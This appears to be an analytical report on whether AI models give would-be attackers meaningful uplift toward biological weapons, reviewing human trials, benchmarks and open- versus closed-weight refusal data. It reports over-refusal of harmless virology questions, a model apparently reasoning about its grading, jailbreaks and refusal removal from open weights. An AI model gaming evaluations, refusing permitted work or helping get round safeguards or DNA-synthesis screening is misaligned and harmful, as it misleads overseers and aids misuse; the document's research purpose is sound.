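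One group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. Another group used only a search engine, and a third used the model from the start. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much the model helped with writing a new plan and with improving an existing one. At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

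Gupta and colleagues required material uplift to be a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale on some measure, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift, and the chemical plans improved only on some operational measures, and only in revision.

Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones. A model can therefore give someone expert-quality text without clearly improving their plan, so impressive answers are not a reliable measure of danger.

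This does not prove that the model was useless for biological planning. A model that greatly helped people to start a plan, but not to revise one, would fail the standard. Experts also estimated the chance of success for plans that nobody could carry out, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are projections. But the biological scenario included well over 100 people, so the result deserves more weight than the null results of 2024.

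Together, the two 2026 studies support a narrower version of premise 1. Models help novices answer difficult biology questions far better than search engines do, but there is much less evidence that they help novices plan a biological attack. Differences in the models and participants may explain some of this contrast. The tasks probably explain some of it too, because one bad step can ruin a whole plan, while each question is answered separately. Gains on questions also do not necessarily carry over to practical work. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with models completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

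### How refusals, time and skill affect the result

When a model refuses to help, a trial measures the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. In RAND's trial, one of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to Google. Their plans scored about as well as those of the internet-only teams, but this may reflect the refusals more than the chatbot's knowledge.

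OpenAI avoided this problem for its experts by giving them a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4, which does not refuse requests. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts gained more, but it's impossible to tell whether this was because they knew more biology or because their model did not refuse. The experts' version is more relevant to open-weight models, since people who have the weights can remove the refusals.

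By 2025 refusals seem to have been less of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure does not support so strong a conclusion, because it comes from software that searched participants' written comments for mentions of difficulty, and the instructions for those comments did not ask about safeguards. The same analysis also marked 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model, as having been refused by one. Questions about laboratory troubleshooting are also less likely to trigger a refusal than an open request for help with a weapon.

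More time generally helps people with models more than people without them. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with models kept improving their scores on most tests as they worked, while those without models barely improved. This suggests that OpenAI's trial, where each task took 20 to 30 minutes on average, could have understated how much GPT-4 can help. Participants in that trial were not short of time, though, as only 2 of the 100 failed to finish within the five-hour limit. RAND's teams had weeks and still gained nothing measurable from using models, so extra time does not make up for a weak model or one that refuses requests.

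The effect of participants' skill is less clear. OpenAI observed that experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than students did. RAND's least experienced teams did badly even with chatbots, but RAND had no equally inexperienced team without one, so its study doesn't show how much worse they would have done alone. OpenAI found no link between participants' previous use of chatbots and their accuracy, although the groups were small.

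People are overconfident both with and without models. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their answers, those who said 100% scored about 45% on average with models and about 35% without them. A confident mistake only loses a mark on a written test, but it could waste months of real work, so a gain in test accuracy may overstate how much a model helps in practice.

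### What question benchmarks can and cannot show

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that they put directly to a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, the best known in this field, covers problems that arise in virology experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

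In the version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used, each question came with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it identified every true statement and no false one. Guessing would get a question with four statements right one time in 16 (about 6%), and one with ten statements right about one time in 1,000. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, close to what guessing would earn on the shortest questions, so searching the internet had helped them little with this kind of problem.

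A high score is good evidence that a model has specialised knowledge that a novice would struggle to find by searching. It does not measure uplift, because the test involves no user and no comparison group. Novices who used the models scored lower than the models did alone, and the gap shows how far users can fall short of what a model can do. A big advantage of benchmarks for studying open-weight models is that anyone can run them cheaply on each new release and on modified versions of it.

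SecureBio publishes the scores of models from nine companies over more than three years, on more than a dozen measures. It reports that the leading models have passed expert baselines and are still improving. But a test loses its value once most models do well on it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that all the publicly described benchmarks had quickly become saturated, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skills. The benchmarks leave out many complications of real work, so it is hard to know what high scores mean for the risk.

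RAND examined the problem question by question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A common version of it uses this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

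Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1.5 and two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On a question of difficulty 0, their chances of a correct answer are 98.9% and 99.8%, so the question barely separates them. On a question of difficulty 3.5, the chances are 32% and 68%.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. A smaller set of harder tasks still does, and recent gains are concentrated among the difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risks. A flat overall score can therefore hide progress on the questions that matter most. An easy test can also make an open-weight model look equal to a stronger closed one when both reach the top score.

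### Applying the results to open-weight models

Very little of this evidence comes from open-weight models. Meta's trial used one, Llama 3, but it dates from 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trials used closed models, and the main models that Zhang and colleagues name are also closed. RAND and the Amazon-led researchers did not name the models they tested.

Applying the large gains in the Scale AI and SecureBio study to open weights requires assuming that an open model is about as good at these tasks as the closed models of mid-2025, and that users can run it with comparable tools. A similar score on a saturated benchmark is not enough to establish the first assumption. Participants in that study could switch between several leading models, and they used Google's Deep Research, a service that searches the web and writes long reports, in 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. Someone with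 a downloaded model would have to set up something similar or do without it.

A trial of a closed model that sometimes refuses may instead understate what an equally capable open model could do for someone who has removed its refusals, as long as removing them does not also damage its abilities. After the Amazon-led study found uplift in the radiological scenario, Amazon trained the model further and updated the filters around it, and a repeat of the test showed no material uplift. Amazon could not have relied on either measure if the weights had been public.

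## From written advice to laboratory work

Premise 2 is that a model's help eases a constraint that actually stops attackers. For biology, the usual objection is that attackers lack skill more than information, and that nobody learns laboratory technique from a chatbot. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with models completed a full set of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, which seems to support the objection. But a reanalysis in November 2026 found that about half of the model users who started one particular task were following a plan that could not have worked, so better information might have helped them.

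### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and that written instructions convey poorly. For example, a bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic. An experienced baker can feel when to stop, but a beginner may stop too early or keep adding flour and end up with a dense loaf, and a longer recipe would not help the beginner much.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an article from SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is something an expert could write down but usually hasn't, like how to adjust a bread recipe on a humid day. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, like knowing how the dough should feel. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group, like the staff of a bakery who each know part of the job.

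A language model could plausibly help a good deal with weak tacit knowledge, which is often written down somewhere a beginner would never find, such as a forum post or a footnote. But it can describe physical sensations, such as the feel of dough, only in words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship and could not get them by reading the entire internet. If Olvera is right, a novice might still be unable to do the work even with a model that answers every written question correctly.

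### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this directly between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology.

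Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory, to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, and completing all three was the main outcome that the researchers had registered in advance.

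The participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. They knew the goal of each task but had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but could not message anyone, post on forums or study between sessions. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

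| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result was surprisingly poor, because Zhang and colleagues found that models of the same generation made novices three or four times as accurate on written questions.

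Models seemed to help most with growing cells. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and the dropouts may have differed between the two groups.

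The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This count overstates the evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can be counted several times. An analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

### What the intervals rule out

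The interval around 0.79 is very wide. Models could have cut novices' chance of completing the core sequence by three-quarters or made it 2.6 times as high, so the trial rules out a fivefold improvement but not a doubling.

Before the results came in, subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would finish. This was far too high for the group with models, where 27% would have been about 21 people and only four finished. But the forecasters may have been right about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances, because their figures imply a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval.

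The evidence is clearer on the difference between the groups, which matters more for the amount of harm. A standard calculation from the published counts gives an interval from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. The forecasters expected a 15-point gain, which is well outside that interval.

The test was weak because so few people finished. With only nine completions, two more in the group with models would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The researchers had sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of one group and 40.4% of the other would succeed. Using the completion rate they saw without models, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, about one time in four.

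*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports results from a statistical model fitted to all five tasks together. The estimated ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates use more information than the comparison of four people with five, but the researchers devised the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar.

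A ratio of 1.42 would raise a 10% chance of success to about 14%. The researchers call this increase modest, which it is for a student trying to learn a technique, but it may not be modest for a weapons risk because the intervals include a doubling of the chance of success. A doubling at every scale of attack would also double the expected deaths from novices' attacks.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

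*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four and three, although the text mentions only one extra success in the internet-only group, which would make its total two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals are weak evidence of what novices can do alone.

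The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for statistical significance to be a sensible goal, and that future studies should record in detail where a model helps and fails.

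### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, later reviewed Active Site trial participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focusing on the DNA task. For that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way of joining them before they needed any practical skills.

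In the original analysis, this desk work looked easy. Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those seemed to have requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 assembled the DNA correctly, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right combination with an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

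If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed even with a workable plan, and say only that the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%.

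The models had often given wrong advice about this task. The trial's own researchers had also noticed that models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences, and that people with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The internet-only group did about as well on the task, so the models' advice was not obviously worse than what people could work out for themselves, but it was no better either, even though the task required no manual skill and should have suited a language model.

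By contrast, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. For these two tasks, at least, the novices had more trouble getting the right answer than learning the manual skills.

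Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Findings about language models tend to go out of date quickly. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings, and that most had failed or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication.

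However, newer models are still unreliable at planning this kind of work from beginning to end. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could design complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks in all ten attempts. The failed answers were mostly close to correct, with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check but a novice would struggle to find. Active Site's version of the task was simpler than a real project, so a model could now get that version right and still mislead someone attempting a real project.

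### How high the barrier is

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, gave the fullest sceptical account before any of these trials. They describe an attack as a chain in which the attacker starts with an intention and an idea, produces a living organism, and then grows, tests and spreads it. Information is usually an early link. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and a thorough understanding of laboratory work, so the chance of a successful attack may stay low even if models make information much easier to get. At the time, they knew of no study that had tested how information from a model affects the later steps.

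Active Site's trial has since tested part of that connection, and most of its limits support the sceptics' case. Participants did not have to find or equip a laboratory, or obtain anything from outside. They had the right starting materials for each task and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The nine who completed the core sequence therefore did much less than an attacker would have to. However, participants had only 156 hours and could not ask anyone for help or take a course, both of which a determined person could do.

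Jia and colleagues think the phrase "tacit knowledge" makes the barrier sound higher than it is, because people use it for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure no one has seen before. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Their estimates are weeks to months for learning to follow a long procedure reliably, months to years for learning to adapt it to local conditions, and years for learning to solve new problems. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

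They also point out that those skills are common. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, including some in high school, compete in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. They add, in a passage that Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, that they do not think everyone who learns basic skills is immediately equipped to develop a biological weapon.

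The trial gives some support to the view that novices can learn laboratory work without a teacher. Most of the novices learned to grow cells that way in eight weeks. The support is weaker for producing the virus, which only 18% managed with models and 12% without, although participants could not start that task until they had succeeded at growing cells. Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. The answer depends on the organism and the plan, so a trial with a harmless virus cannot settle it.

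Someone without the skills might also get the work done by other means. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request therefore needs less skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. The study does not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. Rodriguez and colleagues, whom Turner (2026) quotes in *November 2026 links*, nonetheless write that if lack of skill really is insurmountable, biosecurity specialists should worry more about insiders and about AI agents misusing commercial or remotely operated laboratories.

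### Novices and trained people

Active Site's trial may also have tested the wrong people. The bad advice that defeated many novices in the DNA task might have delayed a trained biologist by only an afternoon. Some past attackers had scientific training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the US Department of Justice attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. Trained people will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. If so, a developer that waits for a trial to show uplift among novices will learn of the danger late.

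The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and the access to materials that an attack would require. If one person in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, the expected number among those 30,000 would be 0.03, compared with about 8,000 in the world's whole population. Even a tiny chance of success for each novice could then outweigh a large one for each expert. (The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, which may be false.)

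Many people fall between these groups. They have a biology degree or some laboratory experience but could not carry out an attack today. They may be the most important group for premise 2, because they outnumber the 30,000 many times over and already have the basic manual skills. What they lack is often a specific piece of knowledge or help with a step that keeps failing. A good model might supply either.

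There is very little laboratory evidence on how AI models affect the work of trained people. The Active Site researchers checked whether previous experience of biology changed the effect of models on participants' success at growing cells, and found no sign that it did. But 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the check could hardly have shown how models affect trained people. Some research groups have published demonstrations of scientists working faster with AI, but these are not randomised comparisons. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of weapons-relevant uplift among trained people.

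Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in an essay for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that work on such trials should begin now because they will be much harder to design. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so researchers could give each one two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the results.

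### Trials and irreversible releases

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Developers usually release a model within a few days or weeks of finishing it. Righetti therefore does not expect a trial before every release, and proposes running one about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers rely on are accurate.

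The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards in response to bad news, and that a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti notes that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. The developer of an open-weight model would need laboratory evidence before release, or a margin of safety wide enough to do without it.

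## How open-weight models compare with closed ones

Premise 3 is that closed models withhold dangerous help and open-weight models do not. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and they answer far more dangerous biology questions than the most cautious closed models do. But several closed models answer such questions just as readily, and there is little direct evidence on how far behind open-weight models are in biology. The clearest advantage of a closed model is that its developer can see how people use it and change its safeguards after release.

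### The capability gap

The most thorough public comparison covers GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

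CAISI calculated overall ability from 15 benchmarks, using a simpler form of the item response theory that RAND applied to biology questions. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. The benchmarks cover programming, computer security, mathematics and general science, but none tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so the six-month figure is only indirect evidence about biology.

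The gap also varies a lot from test to test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 may be weaker at programming than at science. But scores on GPQA Diamond are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room to tell models apart, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. The near tie is therefore weak evidence that open models have caught up in biology.

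An open-weight model six months behind the best closed ones is still good enough to matter. The novices in the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site used closed models from mid-2025 or earlier. If a model's overall ability is a fair guide to its ability in biology, anyone has been able to download a model at least as good as those since June 2026, though without the research tools that some of the novices had.

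The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a more precise estimate of the gap, but only for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with an earlier closed model that did about equally well. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model four months older, and on long simulated attacks it equalled one almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The lag in biology could be longer if a company trains its models mainly to program, or shorter if a model knows the virology literature well but loses track of what it is doing in a long attack on a network.

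The evidence on biology is second-hand. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, relying on a report by TechCrunch, says that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. That suggests the gap in biology is not dramatically wider than in hacking. But the article gives no scores and does not describe the biology tasks, so it is hard to know how relevant they are to weapons.

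Newer open models have received even less testing of this kind. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. There appears to be no published biosecurity score for K3.1 Pro. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

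The nearest thing to a biology result for the Kimi models comes from LatchBio, a company that tests models on ordinary biological research. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* places Kimi K3 close to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model about five months older, on LatchBio's own benchmarks. It also reports that K3 showed signs of thinking about how it would be graded in more than a quarter of its attempts at one set of tasks, nearly eight times as often as any other model tested. K3 may therefore be less useful to a working biologist, or to an attacker, than its scores suggest.

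Closed models have meanwhile kept improving. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio recorded 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the highest score it had seen. About six months later, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, scored roughly 61%. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%. If open models trail by six months in virology too, the best of them would now score about 52%, well behind the leading closed model but still more than twice the expert baseline. A steady lag therefore delays open models from reaching a dangerous level of ability but does not prevent it.

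### Which models refuse

The broadest evidence on refusals comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that SecureBio researchers built to measure both dangerous answers and needless refusals. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists may need help with. The other 144 are harmless and should get an answer.

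The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times between April and July 2026. An answer counted as a refusal if a filter blocked it or a jury of three smaller models judged that it left out the substance of the request. The researchers retested four leading closed models on 2 July. The table lists some of the models and the share of the 398 dangerous questions that each one refused.

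| Model | Weights | First test | Retest in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 47.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | – |

Every open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, but so did many closed models. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12%, OpenAI's GPT-4 generation 11% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4 28.1%, although its developer also made the strictest models in the test. Premise 3 is therefore true of some closed models and false of others, because developers of closed models can withhold help but don't always do so.

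CAISI's results on its own biology questions support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counted as much as a correct one.

CAISI tested the US models with their filters on, as ordinary customers get them, and GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone hosting it privately would run it. This fairly compares what the two kinds of user can obtain, but it cannot separate the effect of filters from that of refusal training, so it does not show that Z.AI trained its model less carefully. Publicly available jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But a person who hosts the model privately can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats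 its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

GLM-5.2 looks worse in SaferAI's test, where it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. SaferAI probably got a different result because it used different tasks, perhaps ones that looked more like normal research. Refusal rates depend so much on the choice of questions that they are only useful for comparing models on the same questions.

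### What one more open model adds

Premise 5 is that the help is not already available elsewhere, including from rival models. Marshall and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain from what they call "model shopping", taking each question to whichever model would answer it. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and further models added nothing.

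One more model that answers questions like these hardly changes an attacker's chance of getting an answer. It may change the chance that the answer is right, which the benchmark does not measure. The marginal risk of a new open model therefore depends mostly on how much more capable it is than the best model that already answers, and little on its refusal rate.

By that standard, GLM-5.2 seems to have added little. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was already available to download, and CAISI's scores for the two on general science are almost the same: 91.4% and 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, and 74.5% and 73.5% on a set of science olympiad problems, with margins of error of two or three points. These tests don't measure biosecurity and might miss a difference that matters, but the scores show no sign of a jump in capability.

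Publishing the weights of a leading closed model would be different, because it would give attackers several months of progress at once. If rivals would release an equally good open model six months later anyway, publishing the weights would add risk mainly during those six months. In the invented example from earlier, an advantage of half a percentage point over the existing open model added 500 expected deaths per decade. Six months is a twentieth of a decade, so a six-month head start would add 25 expected deaths.

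This calculation favours openness because it assumes that the release does not help rivals to improve. Other developers can build on published weights, so they might reach the next level sooner. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have released an equal model in six months.

### Safeguards that block biologists

Models with strict refusals can also turn away harmless questions. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous questions, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The harmless questions they refused were mostly about virology, biosafety and other topics close to the dangerous ones, so these refusals might affect a virologist every day but would seldom affect a schoolteacher.

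In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how a laboratory method for preparing patient samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models all answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, graded the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

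This was one question with one grader, and the open models scored their 85% at their maximum effort setting, while Claude Opus 5 ran one level lower. None of them beat it at the same nominal setting. Still, the comparison shows that a biologist whom Claude refuses to help can get a good answer elsewhere within minutes. Over-refusal therefore not only annoys a closed developer's customers but also drives some of them to models with weaker safeguards, where the developer can no longer see what they are doing.

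A model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in its first test and 73.5% in its second, while its answers to the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues recommend reserving the dual-use material for verified scientists, which only a closed service can do.

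### Watching how people use a model

Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies of their models, but many people use open models through a hosting company, which could monitor their requests. Constantinides and Quick used open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that run the models. Those companies can add ready-made filters. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

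A person can avoid all of this by choosing a less careful host or running the model privately, so monitoring hosted open models will mostly catch careless people. That helps somewhat, because attackers are often careless, but it is much weaker than a check that every user has to pass.

Good open models also reduce the value of monitoring closed ones. If the best open model is much worse than the best closed one, an attacker has to choose between better help and privacy. As the gap narrows, an attacker gives up less help by using an open model privately, so a company that monitors its own service will see fewer of the people it most wants to find.

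### Finding and fixing weaknesses

GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example of a developer repairing a safeguard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of the model, some with their safeguards switched off. One test measures whether, and how well, a model will help someone get around DNA-synthesis companies' screening of orders. With OpenAI's biology filters off, earlier models had refused every request on this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

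SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI had supplied updated versions by 6 November, and the repaired model refused every request even with the filters off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, so the refusals were blocking real ability.

Ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault, because the versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout. Filters around the model blocked the requests that it failed to refuse despite its training. SecureBio still considers the repair important, because a jailbreak might get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

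OpenAI made this repair before release, and a developer of open weights could have done the same. Some of these developers do delay release for such work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (attacks on flaws in software), offered the model through its own service first, and promised the weights by 4 November. Both companies were worried mainly about hacking, but developers could use the same kind of delay to test for biological risks.

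Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model. If the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had been open-weight, its refusal training would have been the only safeguard released with the weights, and a fault found a week after publication would have stayed in every downloaded copy. OpenAI also had filters on the closed model, and could have changed either the filters or the training later.

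The July retest of the four closed models shows how quickly such changes can happen. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points. Google's external filters accounted for none of its refusals in the first test and almost all of them in the second. But GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. A company that can change a safeguard can also weaken it, by accident or to please customers, and the public may not find out unless somebody repeats the test. An open model at least stays the same after testing until somebody modifies it.

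The safeguards on closed models also fail against people who deliberately try to defeat them, which the BioTIER test did not do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort needed to jailbreak them varies widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work as the other. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

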